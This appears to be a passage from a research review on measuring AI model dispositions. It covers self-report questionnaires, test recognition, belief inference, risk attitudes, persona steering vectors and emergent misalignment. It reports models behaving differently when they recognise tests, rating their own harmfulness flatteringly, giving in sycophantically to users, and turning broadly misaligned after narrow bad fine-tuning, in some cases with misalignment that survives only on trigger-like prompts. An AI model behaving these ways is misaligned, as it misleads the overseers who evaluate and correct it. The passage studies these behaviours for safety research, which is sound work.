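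Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0 per cent for masculine and feminine associations. Consensus accounted for 32.1 per cent, and bias and random variation for the remaining half or so. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without idiosyncrasy, they never found more than 0.033 per cent using the same analysis, so the method did not create the effect.

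The 16.9 per cent figure is compatible with the finding that bias makes up 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models' questionnaire scores. The 16.9 per cent is a share of all variation in single ratings, including variation between words and between repetitions.

The idiosyncrasy term could still include another kind of response style. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than other models might rate a fairly masculine word at 7 instead of 6 and a fairly feminine one at 1 instead of 2. Its average would be no higher than other models', so this tendency would count as idiosyncrasy rather than bias.

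A further test makes it unlikely that models differ only in how much they stretch the scale. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, and then from other models' deviations. If stretching were the only difference, every model's deviations would follow the same ranking of the words, and another model's deviations should predict them about as well as its own. Instead, a model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variance as other models' did. With the raw ratings, which still contained consensus and bias, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49. These ratios don't measure how accurate the predictions were, because explaining 2 per cent of the variance instead of 1 per cent would also give a ratio of 2.

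The result is good evidence that models' weights contain lasting differences besides response bias, but it is less clear that those differences amount to anything like a trait. If a model gives an uncommon word strange ratings for both taste and smell, it may simply have the wrong idea of what the word means. The experiment also used only one prompt wording per scale, so it did not test whether the idiosyncrasies survive rewording. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these idiosyncrasies persist when a word appears in context, and whether they predict what a model does.

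### Self-descriptions that do not match conduct

A questionnaire with balanced keying can remove response bias, but the answers are still only self-reports. A model could describe itself as calm on every item, whichever direction the item is keyed, and still behave differently when given a task.

*The Personality Illusion* compared how models describe themselves with how they behave. Twelve post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-control, then took part in adapted psychological experiments. In one, they decided how many cards to turn over when some cards won points and others lost them. In another, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether they changed their answer to agree with the user.

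Post-training made the models' self-descriptions steadier, with variability in Big Five scores about 40 per cent lower than in models without it. But only about 24 per cent of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that research on people would suggest, which is close to chance. Prompting models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores so much that the prompted models could be identified from those scores alone, but how often models gave in to the user was almost no help in identifying them.

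The comparison was arguably unfair, because the Big Five are broad traits that seldom correlate with a particular behaviour at more than about 0.2, even in people. The same group therefore asked narrower questions in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, such as turning over cards carefully in this card game. Each model answered and then did the task under about 54 combinations of settings. The team checked whether a model was more likely to act that way in the settings where it stated a stronger intention.

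When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between a model's answers and its behaviour averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, similar to what psychologists find in people. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour even then. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The correlation for honesty, measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and held up on review, fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

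The sycophancy result shows how a test can create the consistency it measures. The models' stated intentions about sycophancy were fairly similar whether the questionnaire and the behavioural test shared a conversation or not, but their behaviour differed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model asked to evaluate a way of behaving tends to adopt it, as long as the questions remain in the conversation. The questionnaire therefore acted as an instruction, and the resulting behaviour looked like a disposition. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall between stated intentions and behaviour when the conversations were separate.

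In a test of implicit bias, which looked for stereotyped associations, models behaved almost identically in the two arrangements, but a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers (a correlation of −0.66 in separate conversations). A self-description can therefore be linked to a lasting tendency but in the opposite direction to what it claims.

Contreras asked about things that language models do, which removed the other objection, that human traits don't fit them. He also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts from the same 25 models. Three LLM judges rated all the replies for the five tendencies in his questionnaire, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies. The people and the judges broadly agreed about how the models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09.

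The human ratings were most reliable for caution, yet the models' own accounts of how guarded they were correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average in guardedness, while human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Wordiness was the one partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though that figure is uncertain with 25 models. The study used only 20 prompts, but it gives some support to the view that models have dispositions, because observers could see differences in caution that the models' questionnaire answers did not reflect.

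*AgentHabit* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that carry out everyday tasks. Across 23 aspects of behaviour, 14 models' accounts of what they typically do only partly matched what they did.

A model could describe itself consistently but inaccurately if it drew on general knowledge about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine models, three of them run both with and without reasoning. They measured how often each model did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back, and asked it to predict its own rates in different conditions. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0 per cent of the time on every subject. This prediction is perfectly consistent, but it does not help identify the subjects on which the model does give in.

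When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with what they did at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the models' answers about how "capable AI agents in general" would behave predicted their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it at 0.35. Newer and larger models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no detectable advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering, with their own rates of harmful behaviour put about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent.

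Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. This would explain why a model describes itself the same way each time it is asked, and why different models describe themselves similarly. It may also help explain the Mainz study, in which models consistently described themselves as more agreeable and emotionally stable than people do. The shared picture is a lasting feature of the weights, but it is knowledge about AI assistants in general, so it is little help in predicting how a particular model will act.

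### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests do not rely on a model's description of itself, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It could then behave the same way across a hundred test scenarios and differently with users.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three proprietary families.

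Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can do this may not think about it unasked, or act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post about Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, discusses evidence that recognition also affects what models do. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and had a judge model assess whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, the report gives little idea of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

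Other evidence suggests that the effect of test awareness on behaviour depends on the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened models' internal signs of test awareness. Safety-relevant behaviour changed, but by different amounts and in different directions across models. Models that mention being tested also often behave more safely, so a model can look safer partly because it has recognised the test, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out. A model may also behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that nothing there has real consequences.

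Tests can overstate how cautious a model is if it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model acts cautiously in 95 per cent of the situations it takes for tests and 60 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will be cautious in 88 per cent of them (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60). If it mistakes only 10 per cent of real conversations for tests, it will be cautious in about 64 per cent of those conversations. Running a thousand more test scenarios on different subjects would give 88 per cent again, because the model would still recognise the same share of them as tests.

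More realistic tests would help, but there is a limit to how realistic some can be. Doris argued that evidence of a trait must include situations that make the behaviour difficult. For an AI system, these might include a chance to deceive its developers or disable a safeguard. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, so the situations that would reveal most about its honesty or caution are among the hardest to disguise.

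A tester can instead compare a model's behaviour when it takes a situation for a test with its behaviour when it does not. If the two match, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, the tested contexts are a much better guide to ordinary use. Sorting the cases is difficult because a model's written output doesn't always show that it suspects a test. A tester who relies on that output will count some recognised tests as unrecognised, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

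## Whether an inferred disposition predicts new behaviour and has an internal cause

A pattern that remains after a tester has ruled out response bias and test recognition may still hold only in the contexts tested so far. A stronger test is to infer a tendency from some contexts and use it to predict behaviour in others. Suppose a model warns users about investments and medicines more often than other models do. If it does so because it is cautious, it should also ask more often than they do before deleting a file. A tester who writes this prediction down before running the file tasks can't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

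The prediction must also be more accurate than one based on the average model. If the average model asks first in 60 per cent of file tasks, someone who predicts 60 per cent for every model will be roughly right without knowing anything about the individual models. An inferred tendency is useful only if it helps predict which models will be above or below the average. Kriegmair and Wulff ran a test of this kind on word ratings, predicting a model's peculiarities on one scale from its peculiarities on the others. Other researchers have tried it with decisions.

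### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder asked whether language models act as if they hold beliefs, in the interpretationist sense that an observer can predict their behaviour by attributing beliefs to them. Nine models answered yes-or-no questions without being able to be certain of the answers, in three domains of 500 cases each. In one, they read profiles of real patients who might have chronic kidney disease. In another, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

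Every model answered 16 questions about each case. In three, it rated how likely the event was, as a number, as a range, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In one, it made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other twelve, it made a decision on stated terms, which were framed in three ways. For example, under one framing the model was told to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 per cent. Under another, it was told that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Under the third, it was offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is z, the bet gains 4z − (1 − z) = 5z − 1 points on average, which is positive when z is above 0.2. An agent that cares only about the average result should therefore treat the three prompts alike.

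Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, the probability of a yes depends on z like this:

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and βⱼ must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The model's threshold for the decision is the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, which is where logit(z) = −αⱼ / βⱼ. The larger βⱼ is, the more sharply behaviour changes around the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and βⱼ = 3, the probability of a yes is 8 per cent when the belief is 0.1 and 83 per cent when it is 0.3. With βⱼ = 0.5 the figures are 40 and 57 per cent, so the belief affects the decision much less.

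These restrictions make the test informative, because a flexible enough formula could turn one number into any behaviour. Allowing a second hidden number or a more flexible curve did not noticeably improve the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder kept a fifth of the cases for testing. For each of these, they estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for less capable models were much less accurate.

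In a harder test, the formula was fitted to some framings in two domains and then used to predict decisions under a new framing in the third, such as bets about Werewolf. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but lost much of their accuracy for the weaker ones. The framing itself also affected the weaker models, which often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet. Smolin and Wilder say this could be interpreted as risk aversion. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

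With the best models, asking directly for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. A model can estimate the probability of kidney disease well even though models describe their own caution or sycophancy badly, because that probability is a statement about the patient rather than the model.

The study also examined whether beliefs belong to the weights or to the instance. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times. Smolin and Wilder then copied each line of reasoning into five instances and asked each instance for a probability. Differences between the lines of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the answers to a case. This share is the repeatability, with the lines of reasoning treated as the individuals. Instances with the same weights and the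 same case held reliably different beliefs because of chance differences in their reasoning, much as the cloned mollies came to differ in how far they swam. Answers from one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, but answers from the same line usually predicted them better.

### From beliefs to traits

A belief about a patient is not a trait, because it should change from one patient to the next, whereas a trait such as caution should show in how a model treats all of them. Much of the predictive success may also come from the cases themselves. An elderly patient with diabetes and high blood pressure is plainly at greater risk than a healthy young one, and any competent reader's answers would reflect this, however the question was put. Since the predictions concern which cases a model will act on, they could be just as accurate if all nine models had the same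 character.

The threshold, meaning the probability at which a model acts, is the closest thing to a trait in this framework. If the prompt doesn't set one, a cautious model might screen patients at a lower probability than other models would. The strongest models come close to following an explicit threshold, which is a strong situation, like a red light, and leaves little room for their own attitudes. A low threshold is cautious when screening patients but rash when voting to eliminate players on thin evidence, so a model with low thresholds for both would be quick to act rather than cautious.

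In the strongest models, something stable lay behind the answers and carried over to new framings and subjects. This result weakens one general argument against traits, that models' answers depend too much on framing to reflect anything stable. It makes stable traits more plausible than they seemed from the questionnaire studies, but traits themselves still have to be measured.

### Risk attitudes in three tasks

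Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to distinguish models that fail to notice danger from models that notice it and carry on. Six models and 100 people steered a drone across a grid with walls and unpredictable wind, assigned simulated patients to one of five levels of urgency, and divided money among three assets of low, medium and high volatility. In every task they also rated the danger from 0 (safe) to 100. The team sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), and fitted a curve for each model showing the expected category at each level of reported danger. They took the area under the curve, a number between 1 and 5, as the model's risk attitude.

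The table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6) and adds up each model's ranks.

| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Five of the models kept exactly the same order in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks, a Kendall's W of 1.00, but only after excluding Grok 4. Kendall's W runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far apart the models' rank totals are:

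W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of tasks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. With Grok 4 included, the average total is 10.5, so S is 97.5 and W is 12 × 97.5 / (9 × 210), or 0.62. That falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Removing the one model that disagrees is bound to improve agreement, but luck is still a poor explanation for the match among the other five. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, so the chance that three random orders match is 1 in 120², or 1 in 14,400. Being free to drop whichever of the six models fits worst raises this to at most 1 in 2,400. The exclusion weakens the general claim more, because if one model in six reverses its position when the task changes, we can't assume that the next model's attitude to investments will carry over to drones.

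A lasting response bias could also have produced the order, because the danger scale ran in the same direction in all three tasks. Suppose two models behave identically, but one habitually rates danger 20 points higher. That model would look bolder, because when it reports a danger of 70 it acts as the other does at 50. If the lower-rating model's expected category falls in a straight line from 5 at no danger to 1 at maximum danger, its risk attitude is 3.0, while the higher-rating model's is about 3.7. The same gap would appear in every task.

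In the triage task, a bias towards high numbers would count twice. The urgency levels run from 1, for patients who need immediate help, to 5, for those who can wait, so a high number is also the aggressive choice. Reversing both scales in half of the trials would show how much of the ranking is due to this bias. Without that check, the study is good evidence that the five models differ in some lasting way, but weaker evidence that they differ in their attitude to risk.

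The drone task also has problems, which may partly explain Grok 4's odd result. The models rated the danger after the flight, so a rating may reflect how the flight went rather than the belief that guided it. The team also counted moves up or down the grid as cautious corrections when the wind was blowing, although the wind pushed the drone left or right and such moves would not counter it. But the task put the other five models in the same order as before, which would be surprising if it measured nothing.

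Sun and colleagues also report that the models' attitudes span a narrower range than the 100 people's, and they attribute this to training. Sample size alone would produce some of the difference. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the most cautious and most aggressive of 100 individuals will be about five standard deviations apart on average, compared with about two and a half for six individuals.

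### Stated interests and choices

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether models choose what they say they like. They were looking for ways to measure the welfare of AI systems, if such systems have any, and treated preferences as a possible indicator. They asked three Claude models, all now superseded, what they would most like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 repeatedly named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 more often mentioned AI and creativity.

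Fresh instances then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each holding 20 letters to read and answer. The letters in one room were about the model's stated interests. The other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Each model first toured all four rooms to learn what they contained. With no prices attached, Sonnet 4 took 55 per cent of its letters from the room on its stated interests, and Opus 4 took 42 per cent. Sonnet 3.7 took 26 per cent, about what random choice would give.

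In two further conditions, entering a room either cost or earned coins, and the favourite room always had the worst terms. It cost 20 coins when the criticism room cost 2, and paid 2 when the criticism room paid 20. The table shows the average number of letters that two of the models read per session.

| Model | Condition | Favourite topics | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | No prices | 4.6 | 2.0 |
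| Opus 4 | Rooms charge | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4 | Rooms pay | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | No prices | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | Rooms charge | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4 | Rooms pay | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The models stated their interests in separate conversations, so they weren't just acting on an answer from earlier in the same conversation, as Kocielnik and colleagues' models seem to have done with sycophancy. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a preference inferred from one context therefore did predict choices in another. But the experiment didn't offer any model another model's favourite topics. Perhaps almost any chatbot would rather discuss consciousness than read insults or make lists, whatever interests it had stated. Showing that the statements predict what is particular to a model would require evidence that it prefers its own topics to other models' topics.

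The coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a model shows a strong preference if it reads a quarter of its letters in a room that costs ten times as much as another. This assumes the model valued the coins, but nobody had told the models what the coins were for. The rooms also charged or paid for entry, not for reading. Sonnet 3.7 spent much of its time entering and leaving the criticism room to collect coins, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty.

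In a second experiment, the models answered a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, half of it reverse-keyed, with possible totals from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of about 5. When Tagliabue and Dung asked it to put its answer in a block of code, the average rose to 204. The score was steady within one format but did not predict the score in another, let alone the model's choices.

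### Finding a direction inside the model

On the pattern view, accurate prediction in enough new contexts is nearly all the evidence needed to establish a disposition. The causal view requires more, because several unrelated properties could together produce a predictable pattern. Internal causes are much easier to study in language models than in elephants or schoolchildren, because researchers can read and change the numbers inside a running model.

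A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents a token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called its activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that goes with a trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, and Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. To find the vector for sycophancy, say, they instructed a model to be sycophantic, collected its answers and averaged the activations over them. They did the same with the opposite instruction and subtracted:

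v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To strengthen the trait, they added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer while the model was writing, without changing its weights. If a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in sycophantic answers and (1, 2) in the others, v would be the difference, (2, −1). If the activations at some point in an ordinary answer were (2, 2), adding half of v would change them to (3, 1.5), and the model would continue from there.

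Zeng and colleagues used a language model to score how strongly each trait showed, from 0 to 100. Adding the vector had its largest effects on traits the models did not normally display, such as exaggeration, making things up and sycophancy. It had little effect on traits they already displayed, including all nine that concern working as an agent, such as resourcefulness and adaptability. *PERSONA* (2026), a similar study, also found that a trait like dependability was near its maximum before steering.

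A trait that already scores 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, so strengthening its vector is a weak test of whether the vector contributes to the trait. This makes it hard to learn from such a test why a model is ordinarily cautious or dependable. Weakening the vector and seeing whether the trait fades would be more informative, but Zeng and colleagues only strengthened theirs.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions in a model's activations that match the Big Five personality traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and then answer ordinary questions in character. They calculated the activation direction that best predicted each trait score. These directions also separated adjectives that describe opposite ends of a trait, so they captured more than the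 questionnaire's wording.

Steering along these directions worked less well, and it controlled the model's self-description much better than its behaviour. Adding the direction for extraversion changed which statements the model picked from a list to describe its persona. But it had only a limited influence on text the model wrote freely, and other information in the prompt could easily override it.

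### Whether the direction does the ordinary work

Steering a model along a direction in its activations can change its behaviour dramatically even if that direction isn't what normally produces the behaviour. Similarly, people can move a car by pushing it, although the engine normally moves it.

Predicting a behaviour from a direction in a model's activations is also weak evidence that the direction causes it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) looked for five separate traits in a model that worked as an agent. A probe could read one of them, how well the model calibrated risk, with high accuracy, yet steering along the probe's direction did not control the behaviour. The directions that did control behaviour mostly affected a single choice, whether to ask the user or go ahead and act, so the five trait names turned out to refer largely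 to one disposition.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, press the objection mathematically. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector v to a layer is approximately αJv, where α is the strength and J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

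J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. In the layer with two numbers, suppose that only the first affects the output. Then (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 50) all have the same effect, and no amount of observed behaviour could show which of them represents sycophancy.

In their experiments on two small models and five traits, adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to the output. They also compared steering vectors from two methods. In one case, the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions but had similar effects on how positive the text was. However, this comparison was between two steered outputs, which would also be similar if neither vector had done much.

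The mathematical point is correct, but it proves less than it may seem to. All three vectors in the example have a first component of 2, and only that component affects the behaviour. Researchers can therefore use behaviour to identify the part of a vector that matters, even if they can't identify the rest. But they can't tell from behaviour alone whether the model uses that part when nobody is steering it. To test that, they have to remove the direction and see whether the ordinary behaviour disappears.

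### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence of this kind concerns an unwanted disposition. In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same kind of code came with the explanation that it was for a security course, so it depended on what the examples implied about whoever was writing them, not only on the code.

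In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. A version of GPT-4o trained only to give incorrect advice on car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model that the team trained using rewards. This model sometimes referred to having a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

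Training that damaged a model's advice about cars also weakened its refusal to recommend robbery, which suggests that the two behaviours depend on something in common. If they had been separate habits, the training should have left the refusal intact.

Wang and colleagues looked for an internal cause of the misalignment using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had increased most after the bad training, and steered the model with each. The feature they call "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent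 Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open-weight models, with up to 62 per cent of answers misaligned when they steered an aligned model.

Subtracting a feature, however, can counteract a behaviour without removing its cause. Nadaf came closer to removing the cause. He first located a small set of directions in the activations of an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any bad training. He gave the model the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations could only come from the description of the speaker. The directions he found for four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than random ones would.

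Nadaf then deleted whatever part of the activations lay along these directions, adding nothing in the opposite direction, and measured how many answers were misaligned:

| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad training, nothing deleted | 27.7% |
| Bad training, random directions deleted throughout | 27.5% |
| Bad training, persona directions deleted throughout | 0.0% |
| No bad training, persona directions added at full strength | 45.4% |

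The same directions could produce misalignment and were needed for it to develop. But deleting them also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on. Perhaps the bad advice and the wider misconduct have the same cause, which would support a single disposition. Or perhaps a model without these directions can't represent a bad adviser, and so learns nothing from the examples.

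Another result gives some support to the objection about steering. Nadaf deleted the directions from an already misaligned model only while it was answering, which removed about 36 per cent of the misalignment. At least by this method, directions that could make a well-behaved model misaligned therefore accounted for only about a third of the misalignment in a badly trained one. Nadaf can't tell whether the remainder has other causes or whether deletion at that stage is less effective, and all of these measurements come from one model.

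How long such a disposition lasts is also uncertain. After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment by training the model on about 200 harmless examples. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training removed the misalignment from general test results and left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training. A tester who used only general questions would have judged the model consistently well behaved and missed its if-then profile, in which it behaved badly only on that kind of prompt.

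In all of these experiments, researchers created the disposition before looking for its cause. They could use the same method on a trait that a model already has. If removing a few directions made a model give fewer warnings about both investments and medicines and ask less often before deleting files, without changing its other behaviour, that would be strong evidence that its caution is a single disposition.
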